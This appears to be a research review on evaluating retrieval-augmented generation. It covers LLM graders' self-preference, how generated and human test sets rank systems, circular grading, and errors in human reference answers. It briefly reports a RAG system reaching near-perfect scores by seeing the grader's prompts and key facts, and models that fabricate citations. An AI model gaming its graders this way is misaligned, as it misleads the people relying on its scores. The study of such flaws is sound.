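The obvious remedy is to use a grader from another family. A different model from the same family is a poor substitute. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's ratio was still 11.9 for programs written by GPT-oss-120B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.6 for programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. The new grader should also be unrelated to any of the competing systems, or the bias will favour a different one.

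A grader's accuracy matters as well as its independence. Gemma 3 27B showed almost no self-preference, but it wrongly passed about half of the failed tests from other model families, while GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemma would probably remove the preference but make the scores less accurate.

A panel reduces the influence of each grader. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five graders from different families. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell from 20.2 to 4.2 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On IFEval, no member's ratio fell by a clear margin. Voting cannot remove errors that most members share. GPT-5's remaining ratio of 4.2 may also partly reflect mistakes that are hard for any grader to detect.

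Panels with more accurate members had a higher average of the members' individual ratios. The researchers attribute much of a panel's benefit to accurate members, but their analysis does not establish this because it predicts that average rather than the ratio of the members' joint vote.

Giving the grader a reference answer should have much the same effect as giving it a source. Krumdick and colleagues found that references written by people reduce self-preference, but they warn that references written by the grader's own model may increase it.

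Evidence is mixed on whether finer criteria reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues had graders compare answers on one quality at a time instead of making a single overall choice, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Pombal and colleagues found less bias when graders used yes-or-no criteria than when they chose between two answers, but about as much as when they gave a single overall score. In the medical study, removing the five criteria barely changed the bias, which was 1.26 positions without them. However, those criteria were broad, and graders did not have to follow them when ranking answers.

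More reasoning did not help on IFEval. With high reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose from 0.98 to 1.63, with overlapping margins of error.

A team that has to use a related grader can measure the risk by having a grader from an unrelated family score the same stored answers and checking whether its own system does worse relative to the others. As in the medical study, ranks are safer than raw scores for this comparison. If the system does worse, people can read the answers on which the two graders disagree and decide which grader was right.

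## Do generated answer sets rank systems as human ones do?

The experiments on wrong references, style and self-preference each changed one part of the grading procedure. A developer who replaces a human test set with a generated one changes several parts at once, including the questions, their source documents and the reference answers. Researchers measure the combined effect by scoring the same systems on both sets and comparing the rankings.

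### Four pairs of test sets

Van Elburg and colleagues made this comparison for RAG systems. They took four sets of question-answer pairs and had GPT-4o write 100 more from each set's document collection. They did not filter the generated pairs.

| Dataset | Pairs in the human set | Source of the questions | Source of the reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 100 | Crowd workers | Phrases copied from Wikipedia pages |
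| ASQA | 100 | Public set of ambiguous questions | Long answers that people wrote from Wikipedia |
| Launchpad | 94 | Users of a company's chatbot | The chatbot's answers, edited by an expert |
| Sales | 99 | Users of a second company chatbot | The chatbot's answers, edited |

The researchers call all four sets human, but the answers in the two company sets are verified references, which a model wrote and editors checked, so they keep any of the model's wording or omissions that the editors did not change. Only the SQuAD and ASQA results compare generated references with answers that people produced themselves.

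In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote every answer and only the retrieval settings changed. The standard system received up to five passages that were similar enough to the question. The variants received one passage, up to ten, or always ten regardless of similarity. The second experiment kept retrieval fixed and compared five generators: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. The Llama model was missing from the Sales test because the company's platform had dropped it.

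For the retrieval settings, the rankings mostly agreed. Four settings make six pairs, or 24 pairs over the four datasets, so the mean values of Kendall's tau correspond roughly to these counts:

| Measure | Mean tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.84 | 22 of 24 |
| ROUGE | 0.67 | 20 of 24 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.67 | 20 of 24 |
| Context precision | 0.08 | 13 of 24 |

This was a fairly easy test. Systems with more retrieved text did better on most datasets and measures, so the two rankings would be similar mainly if both sets of reference answers gave those systems higher scores. With only four systems, a random order also reaches a tau of 0.67 or more one time in six. Similar results on four datasets make luck an unlikely explanation for the BLEU figure, but the comparisons all used the same four settings.

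Context precision measures whether the relevant passages rank near the top of the search results. On the generated sets, it was high for every setting because the best passage usually came first and was enough to answer the question. On most of the human sets, the system with only one passage scored clearly worse. A developer who measured context precision only on generated questions could miss this difference and conclude that one passage is enough.

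Generated and human answer sets did not reliably rank the generators in the same order. Some combinations of dataset and measure gave a moderate or high tau, but for others tau was close to zero or negative, so the two sets ordered the models differently. Van Elburg and colleagues found no general pattern in which combinations produced agreement. A team choosing between two language models would therefore not know in advance whether its generated set would rank them as a human set would.

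### Did the questions or the answers cause the mismatch?

Van Elburg and colleagues suggest two causes. The generated questions were simpler and more specific, and GPT-4o's references may have favoured answers in GPT-4o's style.

The human reference answers averaged 4 words for SQuAD, 70 for Launchpad and 204 for Sales, whereas the generated ones were about equally long for all four datasets. This difference in length alone can reverse a ranking when answers are scored by word overlap. For example, one model might write a 20-word answer and another a 150-word answer. If both match 10 words, in order, of a 13-word generated reference, ROUGE-L is 0.61 for the shorter answer and 0.12 for the longer one. If they match 15 and 80 words of a 204-word human reference, the scores are 0.13 and 0.45. The retrieval experiment largely avoided this problem because one model wrote all the answers.

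But the generator rankings also disagreed on faithfulness and answer relevance, which don't use a reference answer, so differences between the questions are enough to cause a mismatch. Refusals may be one reason. The systems had instructions to decline if the passages did not contain the answer, and a declined question scored zero on every measure. If vague human questions made one model decline more often than another, that model would score lower on every measure. This is a guess, since the researchers don't trace the reversals to refusals.

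The reference answers may have added to the mismatch, but the study can't show by how much because the questions changed along with the answers. Two human sets of 100 questions might also rank five similar models differently, but the researchers did not compare two such sets as a baseline or test the correlations for significance.

Other studies have varied the questions and the answers separately. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) changed the questions but kept people as the source of the answers. GPT-4 Turbo wrote new versions of two reading tests, CondaQA, which is about negation, and DROP, which is about quantities. One of the researchers removed invalid questions, and three people answered each remaining one. A question stayed in the test only if at least two of them agreed. Five models then answered both the old and new versions,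 with the passage provided and no search step.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |

On CondaQA, GPT-4o moved from last place to first. Four of the ten pairs of models kept their order and six reversed, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.2. On DROP, the five models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated version, but their order did not change.

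An easier test can still rank systems correctly if all their scores rise by a similar amount. On CondaQA, however, the gain ranged from 0.4 points for Llama to 14.3 for GPT-4o. Judging by the percentages, each CondaQA version has little more than a hundred questions, so some of the reversals could be chance, though probably not GPT-4o's rise past all four rivals. Gill and colleagues also found that researchers often preferred the generated questions and edits when asked which followed the instructions better, so checking whether questions are valid evidently does not show whether they are hard enough.

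*The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) comes closest to testing the answer side. It used RAG systems from TREC, a long-running series of contests for search technology, and graded their answers by key facts, which are short statements that a good answer should contain. In the fully automatic version, a model wrote the list of facts for each question and marked which ones an answer contained. The study compared the resulting ranking with rankings based on human marking:

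| Human version | Kendall's tau with the automatic ranking |
|---|---|
| People edited a model's list of facts, then marked the answers | 0.887 |
| People wrote the list themselves, then marked the answers | 0.727 |

A tau of 0.887 means that about 6% of the pairs of systems were ranked in the opposite order, and 0.727 means about 14%. Both comparisons also replaced the human markers, so neither figure measures the effect of the lists alone. The gap between the figures suggests that an edited draft stays close to the model's original, and that a generated set can look better when compared with verified references than with human ones. The same caution applies to the two company datasets of van Elburg and colleagues.

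Still, 0.727 is a fairly high correlation. With the questions held constant, automatic grading by key facts kept most of the ranking, which fits the view that the questions cause much of the trouble. Scores on single questions were far less reliable, with a tau of only 0.30 to 0.44 across all combinations of question and system. A developer can use such scores to compare systems over a whole test, but not to find the questions on which a system fails.

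### What generated questions leave out

For the same dataset, GPT-4o asked which award Ethan Peck won at the 2009 Sonoma International Film Festival. This question is much more specific than the human one about Virginia's state parks, since it contains a name, a year and an event to search for.

Extra detail of this kind can come from the answer itself. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, looked for search terms that a person would probably learn only by reading the results. They used 100 topics, each with a short story about why someone needs information, and about 10,800 queries that people had written after reading the stories. Eight language models then generated 77,004 more. In one story, a friend is worried about mad cow disease after a trip to the UK. People searched for the symptoms in humans, while a model used the terms "prion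 disease" and "Creutzfeldt-Jakob", which appear in neither the story nor any of the human queries.

A program flagged a concept in a generated query if it was missing from the story and from every human query but prominent in the relevant documents. Flagged concepts made up 7.4% of the specific concepts in the generated queries and occurred in 97 of the 100 topics. Human checkers confirmed about two thirds of them under a relaxed standard, so the true share is probably nearer 5%. Two of the five prompts showed the model material from the documents, but the problem persisted under all of the other three, even when the prompt told the model to avoid unsupported concepts.

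These concepts affect the ranking less than their frequency suggests. Removing them from a query changed the search results more than removing random words did, but the concepts explained less than 2% of the variation in the overall evaluation. Ma and colleagues therefore present their method as a check on realism, not as a way to predict how a ranking will shift.

The choice of topics may matter more. In Kucia and Gawlik's university study, the generated questions came from 165 pages and documents. The student questions with an identifiable source came from only 53, and a quarter of those questions came from the academic calendar. Class schedules accounted for 27% of all student questions but 8% of the generated ones. Questions about thesis procedures were five times as common in the generated set.

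Kucia and Gawlik tested three search configurations on both sets. Dense search compares embeddings, and hybrid search adds keyword matching. Each configuration's score is the share of questions for which its first five results included the right source.

| Search method | Generated questions | Student questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (ChromaDB) | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
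| Dense (Qdrant) | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Hybrid (Qdrant) | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

Hybrid search ranked first on the generated set because the set's long questions contain many keywords to match. Keyword matching did not improve accuracy on the students' short questions, so a team that relied on the generated set would have picked hybrid search, the slowest method, for no gain.

Kucia and Gawlik conclude that the ranking reverses, but their figures support a weaker claim. The scores of 0.545 and 0.527 differ by only three correct results out of 165 (90 and 87). The three methods were practically tied on real questions, and the generated set showed a difference that the students would not have noticed. Set size does not explain this, because hybrid search never scored below 0.824 in 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions.

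As a baseline, a program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would score 0.545 on the student set, as much as the best search method, and 0.233 on the generated set. Because the student questions concentrate on a few pages, they are a poorer test of search across the whole collection than the generated ones. The students may also have written unusually short questions because they were filling in a survey.

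These results limit how far van Elburg and colleagues' findings about retrieval apply. They varied how many passages the generator received, while Kucia and Gawlik varied how the search finds passages. A generated set may be adequate for choosing the number of passages but misleading for choosing a search method, because the wording of a question directly affects keyword search.

### More models and different question writers

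The most favourable evidence comes from a larger comparison without retrieval. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) took 100 passages from each of twelve datasets that had human-written questions. Thirteen models wrote new questions about the passages, and the same thirteen answered both sets from memory. They compared the two resulting rankings of the models with Spearman's correlation, the ordinary correlation between two lists of ranks. Like tau, it runs from −1 to 1, but it usually gives higher values for the same pair of rankings.

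| Model that wrote the questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Five models combined | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The headline figure of 0.91 applies to multiple-choice questions. RAG systems mostly give open-ended answers, and on open-ended questions the same combination of question writers reached only 0.61. Majurski and Matuszek write that their findings hold for both formats, but this drop is large enough to matter. The figures also depend heavily on which model writes the questions, and a stronger model does not always write a better test. Gemma 3 27B, an open model that a team can run itself, produced a much better open-ended test than GPT-4.1.

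The comparison may overstate the agreement because a language model had rewritten most of the human questions, adding context so that they made sense without the passage. It also wrote the incorrect options for the multiple-choice version. Both changes make the human set more like a generated one.

The study also gives one reason why scores on generated sets are too high. Some question writers included so much detail that their questions became easier to answer. On the multiple-choice test that GPT-4.1 mini wrote, nearly every model scored close to 100%, so the test barely distinguished them. Van Elburg and colleagues also found that their systems consistently scored higher on the generated sets. A developer should therefore not report a score from a generated set as the share of real questions that a system will answer correctly.

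### Generated labels for search results

Search researchers have compared human and generated test material using many more systems than van Elburg and colleagues did. The search tests label each document or passage by its relevance to a query, rather than providing reference answers, and a system scores well if it ranks the relevant ones first. The results therefore apply to retrieval in RAG, not to the written answers.

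*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 TREC collection with 82 queries. People wrote 51 of them, GPT-4 wrote 18, and T5, a smaller Google model, wrote 13. Human experts and GPT-4 each labelled the passages from 0 to 3. GPT-4 scored them about 0.28 points higher on average, mainly because it gave borderline passages a 1 where people gave a 0.

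To find out whether GPT-4's labels help systems that are themselves built on GPT models, the researchers fitted a linear mixed-effects model. This is a regression that estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant, and that gives every system its own starting level. In shortened form it is

score = β₀ + β₁G + β₂S + β₃(G × S) + other features + α + ε

G is 1 if the labels come from GPT-4 and 0 if they come from people. S is 1 if the system uses a GPT model. α is the system's own starting level, and ε is random error. β₁ is the general effect of GPT-4's labels. β₃ measures self-preference, the extra amount that a GPT-based system gains from those labels compared with a traditional search system. The full version has similar terms for other types of system and for the query's length, difficulty and author.

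The researchers fitted the model twice, once for mean average precision (MAP) and once for NDCG, which also accounts for how relevant each passage is. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if there were no true effect.

| Effect | On MAP | On NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels | +0.069 (p < 0.001) | +0.207 (p < 0.001) |
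| Extra for GPT-based systems | +0.032 (p = 0.006) | +0.018 (p = 0.254) |
| Extra for systems that combine GPT and T5 | −0.027 (p = 0.014) | +0.003 (p = 0.827) |
| Query written by GPT-4, human labels | +0.030 (p = 0.002) | +0.059 (p < 0.001) |

The general effect is much larger than the self-preference, and an equal gain for every system would not change their order. However, the figure of 0.207 is not a plain average. The model lets the effect of GPT-4's labels vary with the length of queries and documents, so β₁ is the effect when those lengths are zero, unless the researchers first centred them on their averages. The direction of the effect is clear, since GPT-4's labels were more lenient overall.

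The evidence for self-preference is weak. The extra gain for GPT-based systems is clear on MAP but not on NDCG. The MAP scores of systems that combined GPT with T5 fell slightly, although a bias towards GPT should have raised them too. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is biased towards systems like itself, and that generated test material may affect comparisons between systems less than it affects their absolute scores. Their results support the second conclusion better than the first.

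Three studies compared how search systems rank under human labels and under model-made labels, and all found strong agreement. *STCALIR* (2026) covers Algerian legal texts, and its labels are only partly model-made. *NormasTCU* (2026) introduces a collection in Brazilian Portuguese, and *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) uses that collection and a second one.

| Study | Search systems | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite order |
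|---|---|---|---|
| *STCALIR* | 11 | 0.82 to 0.89 | 5% to 9% |
| *NormasTCU* | 15 | 0.79 to 0.87 | 7% to 11% |
| *Jev-as-a-Judge* | 16 on one collection | 0.90 to 0.93 | 4% to 5% |

The ranking also depends on which person supplies the labels. In *NormasTCU*, one human annotator's labels moved the third-place system to ninth. Disagreement this large between a model and a human standard therefore does not always mean that the model is wrong.

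High correlations can hide disagreement about the top systems, though. Almost any grader can tell a good system from a very poor one, and every such pair raises tau. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) describes an analysis that removed the weakest systems step by step. When only the top 20 remained, tau fell to 0.51, so about a quarter of the pairs were in opposite order. Developers usually compare strong systems, so this figure is more relevant to them than the correlation over all systems.

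### When a system contains its own grader

A search system can use a language model to score the relevance of each document it retrieves and move the highest-scoring ones to the top. If the same model also supplies the relevance labels for the test, the evaluation is circular, because the system has already sorted its results by the grader's own scores.

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* with the 60 best retrieval systems from the RAG contest at TREC 2024. They graded the systems with UMBRELA, an open-source tool that uses a language model to label relevance.

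1. They ranked the 60 systems by UMBRELA's labels and by human labels. Tau was 0.84, with about 8% of the pairs in opposite order.
2. They re-sorted each system's results so that the documents with the highest UMBRELA labels came first.
3. They ranked the re-sorted systems by both sets of labels again.

Tau fell to 0.63 for all 60 systems, with 18% of pairs of systems in opposite order, and was only 0.44 for the top 20. Twelve systems now had an almost perfect NDCG, above 0.95, under UMBRELA's labels but scored between 0.68 and 0.72 under human labels.

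The re-sorting improved the systems' scores under human labels too, so a developer has good reason to build such a model into a search system. But UMBRELA's labels could not show how large the improvement was.

The drop in tau is harder to interpret than the inflated scores. Re-sorting every system with the same labels makes the systems more alike, and the order of similar systems is less stable under any grader. The top twelve systems differed by only 0.04 under human labels, so some of the disagreement would probably have appeared even with a grader that was not used in the systems. The similarity of the systems does not explain the gap between 0.95 and 0.72.

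The demonstration is also an extreme case, because the systems used exactly the labels on which they were later graded. In practice, a system might use the same model with a different prompt, or a related model, and the effect should be smaller. But it can still be large. One system that a team submitted to the contest contained a model of this kind, and it scored 0.81 under UMBRELA's labels and 0.63 under human ones.

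Dietz and colleagues recommend against using a grading method that may also be part of the systems under test. This advice can be hard to follow, since a team that buys a search component may not know which model it contains. Answers written by people are open to the same problem. In *Insider Knowledge* (2026), a RAG system achieved nearly perfect scores when it had access to the grader's prompts and its human-written list of key facts.

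## How good human-written reference answers are

Studies that compare generated test sets with human ones treat the human set as the standard, so they attribute any disagreement to errors in the generated set. That is fair only if people write good answers. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*. They had people and GPT-4o write answers from the same retrieved passages, then had other people compare the answers.

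### The same task for freelancers and GPT-4o

The questions were the 301 topics of the 2024 RAG contest at TREC. For each topic, the researchers took the 20 passages that a strong retrieval system had ranked highest. They hired 34 freelancers to write answers of about 250 words, with citations. Three freelancers answered each topic, one with a bulleted list, one with an essay and one with a news article, which made 903 human answers. GPT-4o wrote another 903 from the same passages and instructions.

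The freelancers were not allowed to use language models. The researchers recorded their typing, replayed every session to look for pasted text or suspiciously even keystrokes, and had 86 answers written again. It is therefore very likely that people wrote the answers themselves.

The human answers came from inexpensive freelancers who were not experts, though, so the study doesn't measure the best that people can do. On a scale from 1 to 5, the freelancers' median rating was 2 for knowledge of the topic and 1 for expertise. They earned $2.50 per answer and took a little over ten minutes on each. The human answers cost $2,610 in total, and GPT-4o's cost $23.

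The answers differed in several ways:

| | Freelancers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Sources used, out of 20 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| Citations per source used | 2.1 | 1.35 |
| Sources per statement | 1.62 | 1.93 |
| Flesch reading ease (higher is easier) | about 50 | slightly above 20 |

The freelancers wrote shorter statements and cited each one more precisely, while GPT-4o combined several sources in dense sentences. Text with a reading ease score of 50 suits a high-school student, and text with a score of 20 suits a university student.

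The two also cited largely different sources. The average Jaccard coefficient, the number of sources both cited divided by the number either cited, was 0.33. With 6.3 and 9.2 sources per answer, that means they shared about four. Random selections of those sizes from 20 sources would share about three (6.3 × 9.2 / 20 ≈ 2.9). A candidate answer that agrees with one reference could therefore miss much of what is in the other.

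The gap was widest for bulleted lists, where freelancers used 4.4 sources and GPT-4o used 10.8. Freelancers tended to go through the passages in ranked order and copy from them, whereas GPT-4o organised its lists by aspects of the answer.

### Which answers the crowd preferred

For 65 of the topics, 420 crowd workers compared the six answers in pairs. Some pairs appeared in both orders, which brought the total to 1,352 comparisons. Five workers answered seven questions about each comparison, such as which answer was easier to follow, which covered more aspects and which was better overall, for a total of 47,320 judgments.

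A statistical model turned the judgments into a ranking of the six answers to each topic. The best answer received a grade of 6 and the worst a grade of 1. The table shows the average grades over all seven questions.

| Style | Freelancers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Bulleted list | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Essay | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| News article | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| All styles | 3.0 | 4.1 |

The grades are ranks, so they don't measure how good an answer was in itself. Both groups would have averaged 3.5 if they had been equally good, and the averages would have been 5 and 2 if every GPT-4o answer had beaten every human one. The actual averages imply that a GPT-4o answer ranked above a human answer to the same topic about two thirds of the time.

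GPT-4o's lead was statistically significant for every quality except coverage. The judges found its answers easier to follow, although their Flesch reading ease was worse. The Flesch formula is based only on word and sentence length, so it does not measure how clearly an answer is structured. Format mattered almost as much as authorship, with bulleted lists scoring 0.8 to 1.0 grades higher than news articles by the same kind of author.

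The judges did not assess factual correctness, which Gienapp and colleagues left out because it requires comparing each answer closely with its sources. One of the seven qualities is called "topical correctness", but for it the judges were only asked which response better answers the query. They took about 25 minutes for 15 pairs, or 100 seconds per pair to read some 500 words and answer seven questions, which left no time to look anything up. The result shows that readers preferred GPT-4o's text, but it does not establish that the text is a more accurate reference.

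### How far human judges agree

The crowd workers often disagreed with each other. Their average agreement was only 0.19 on Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but allows any number of judges. The researchers then estimated how reliable each worker was and removed roughly the least reliable quarter, which raised alpha to 0.41.

Part of that rise is automatic. The program has no answer key and estimates people's reliability from the pattern of votes, so it tends to remove those who disagree with the others, whether or not they are wrong.

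Workers also disagreed because some pairs of answers were hard to judge. In about a fifth of the pairs, they had no majority on most of the questions. Three of the researchers judged 30 of these pairs and agreed hardly better than chance, with an alpha of 0.03. Without the hard pairs, alpha among the remaining workers was 0.48. When workers rated single answers on a four-point scale, alpha was only 0.21, even after weak judges were removed, so comparing two answers produced much more consistent labels.

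In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found that people struggle with close comparisons. Twenty graduate students compared pairs of answers to a sample of 50 questions. Each pair appeared in both orders, and the two verdicts differed for 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of thirteen models, the verdicts differed for 7.2% and 25.0% on the full question set.

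Feng and colleagues conclude that human labels may not be a reliable gold standard, but their comparison favours the model. Different students saw the two orders, so the human figures include disagreement between people, while the model's figures reflect only its own inconsistency.

A grader can give consistent verdicts that disagree with people's. Gienapp and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same answers in both orders. Agreement between its verdicts in the two orders had an alpha of 0.37 to 0.90, depending on the quality and the prompt, but its agreement with the human labels was only 0.00 to 0.16. Its verdicts on the seven qualities were also strongly correlated, which suggests that it applied one general preference to all seven.

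That agreement is poor even for labels that are only moderately reliable. But GPT-4o graded without a reference answer, and half of the answers it graded were its own, so the result does not apply to an independent grader that checks facts against a reference.

### An overlap test that does not compare human and generated references

Gienapp and colleagues also tested whether overlap measures could reproduce the crowd's rankings. For each topic, they took the best-ranked answer as the reference and ranked the other five by their similarity to it, using BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The average Spearman correlation with the human ranking never exceeded 0.337.

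The highest correlation in the test was 0.477, for BLEU on how easy an answer was to follow. It comes from a simpler task that counted only whether the best and worst of the five answers were in the right order. Each topic contributes 1 if the order is right and −1 if it is wrong, so 0.477 means BLEU was right on 48 of the 65 topics and wrong on 17. Random guessing would be right on about 32.

The reference was the best-ranked answer regardless of who wrote it, and the grades suggest that it was usually GPT-4o's, although the paper's abstract describes the test as a comparison with human-written references. The test is evidence against using overlap measures to rank a handful of answers to one question. It cannot show whether human or generated references rank systems better, because it never used the two separately.

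### Answers written by experts

Specialists with more time might do better than freelancers. *OpenScholar* (2024) describes a RAG system for scientific literature and a test set for it. The test set includes 108 questions with answers by doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who wrote about their own fields without language models and took an average of 56 minutes per answer. Sixteen experts then compared these answers with those of three systems, and nobody judged answers to their own questions.

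| System | System preferred | Tie | Expert preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |
| OpenScholar with a small 8B model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |

The work appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. The University of Washington's announcement, *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research* (2026), gave a preference rate of 51%, which matches the smaller model's rate.

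The answers from OpenScholar with GPT-4o were 2.4 times as long as the experts', so the judges might have rewarded length. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o shorten 50 of these answers to roughly the length of a human answer. The judges still preferred the system's answer or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% at full length. The system's main advantage was coverage, since it can draw on passages from many papers while an expert with an hour reads only a few.

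Here too, the judges rated organisation, coverage, relevance and usefulness, but not correctness. Of the 59 written explanations of their choices, 29% mentioned coverage and 9% mentioned citations.

Studies disagree on whether people or models write better summaries, which also require condensing source texts. In *References Matter* (2025), three master's students usually scored model summaries higher than human ones. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found the opposite with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Crowd workers ranked the human summary above each model's in 66% to 90% of cases. On five-point scales, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while those by GPT-5.4 and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence.

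Liu and colleagues also had four automatic tools check the claims in each summary against outside sources. The human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average. This check is more relevant to reference answers than a preference vote, although the tools can make mistakes too.

People did better in this study even though its models were much newer than the GPT-4o that beat the freelancers, so weaker models cannot explain the result. The human texts and the task probably matter more. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) reports that human summaries of meetings and media interviews miss a large part of the key information. Human summaries of healthcare conversations are fairly complete, which the paper attributes to expert annotators and set procedures, but even these were not consistently better than summaries by modern models.

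### Errors, gaps and outdated facts

Reference answers can also contain mistakes unrelated to writing skill. Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025), in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, rechecked the references for 100 questions that ask for lists, such as comedy films about martial arts from China. A program had derived the lists from Wikipedia's categories, and human raters had vetted them. The researchers collected every answer from the original references or proposed by one of their systems, and looked for evidence in the test documents, on Wikipedia and on the web.

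They concluded that a third or more of the "errors" in earlier experiments were cases where the reference was wrong or debatable. Some listed answers were unsupported, and some correct answers were missing. With the revised references, a standard RAG system found every listed answer for 55% of the questions, up from 35% in the original study.

Not all of that gain comes from better references, because Scales and colleagues also merged passages from the same page after finding that separate passages made the task harder. Even if all of it did, better references would have cut failures by slightly less than a third, from 65% to 45%. The problem is still large, and it arose in the checking, since people had approved these lists.

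Other recent audits found similar faults but do not give a general error rate. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes its developers' audit of the Arabic test sets they used. In about half of the items they removed, at least two judges marked the reference answer as incorrect. The report also cites an earlier audit of fourteen Arabic test sets that removed at most 3.1% of the items from any one set.

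*IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test on Islamic scholarship, used a trial run with language models to find suspicious questions before release. Experts reviewed 462 of them and corrected 112, including 78 revisions to reference answers. The other 350 were sound, so a model's disagreement with the reference usually didn't mean there was an error.

This way of searching saves expert time but cannot find every error. The reviewers for *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test set on long documents, examined questions that one system had answered confidently but incorrectly according to the key. They acknowledge that the overall error rate is therefore unknown. The method also misses every reference error that the system shares, because the two answers then agree. Corrections of this kind can only raise the score of the system used to select the questions, so a fair audit needs some questions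 drawn at random.

Correct references can also go out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) took the questions whose answers change over time from five popular test sets, searched the web for the current answers and compared them with the stored ones. In July 2025, the stored answer differed for 24% of these questions in Natural Questions, 37% in TriviaQA and 64% in BoolQ. One of the five sets still gives China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it.

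These are percentages of the questions whose answers change over time, not of whole test sets. They are approximate, because about a tenth of the answers the researchers checked by hand did not reflect the evidence the search had found. Even so, GPT-4o mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions.

A RAG team can avoid part of this problem by storing a fixed copy of the documents with the reference answers, because an old answer is still right for a question about an old document. The references can become wrong when the team updates the documents but keeps the old answers.

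### Preferred text and verified text

These findings support using generated references. A strong model with good retrieval covers more sources than a hired writer, costs about a hundredth as much, and produces text that readers usually prefer. Even specialists who had an hour per question lost more comparisons against OpenScholar than they won. If the aim is a broad and readable draft, it makes little sense to pay non-specialists to write one from scratch.

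But a reference answer has to be correct, and the expert judges' preference for an answer is weak evidence that it is. They rated the answers of GPT-4o without retrieval as better organised than the human answers and preferred them in almost a third of comparisons. In a separate count, about 79% of the computer science papers and 95% of the biomedical papers that GPT-4o cited did not exist.

Newer models still invent sources when they answer from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found fabricated references in 35.3% of responses from five models released in 2026. Retrieval helps a great deal, and the small version of OpenScholar cited no invented papers. Even a real paper may not support the sentence that cites it. Nature Asia (2026) reports that OpenScholar's developers say systems like it cannot fully automate the synthesis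 of scientific literature.

Human-written reference answers can also be wrong. Nobody checked the facts in the freelancers' answers for the comparison either, and an expert can misread a paper or overlook a newer one. Experiments by Krumdick and colleagues with correct and wrong references suggest that a reference's correctness matters much more than who wrote it.

### Writing, checking and judging

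"Human-labelled" can mean that a person wrote a reference answer, checked a draft against the documents, or judged the answers of the systems under test. Someone who is good at one of these jobs may not be good at another, and the evidence on how well people do each job is different.

Hired non-specialists are least useful for writing reference answers. People are more useful as writers when they know something that the retrieved passages do not contain, such as how a company applies its refund policy in practice. A model that sees only the written policy cannot supply that knowledge.

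Having people check generated references addresses their main weakness, though the measured benefit depends on how many of the references are wrong. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy as a grader rose from 86.8% to 88.4% after people corrected some of its references for a set of deliberately misleading answers.

The quality of a check also depends on the instructions reviewers receive. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists testing a system that answers questions about research papers examined numbers, tables and mathematics closely, but most did not check whether the citations were accurate. The lists that Scales and colleagues had to correct had also passed a human check. A reviewer who has to find the supporting passage for each claim is less likely to approve a mistake that reads well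 than one who only reads the draft.

Judging shows which answers people prefer, and carefully selected judges can do it fairly consistently. It is also faster than writing. Experts in the OpenScholar study spent about five minutes comparing two answers and 56 minutes writing one. But a vote applies only to the two answers compared, while a team can reuse a reference for every later version of its system. Winning a vote also doesn't make an answer a verified reference, because both answers may contain the same error.

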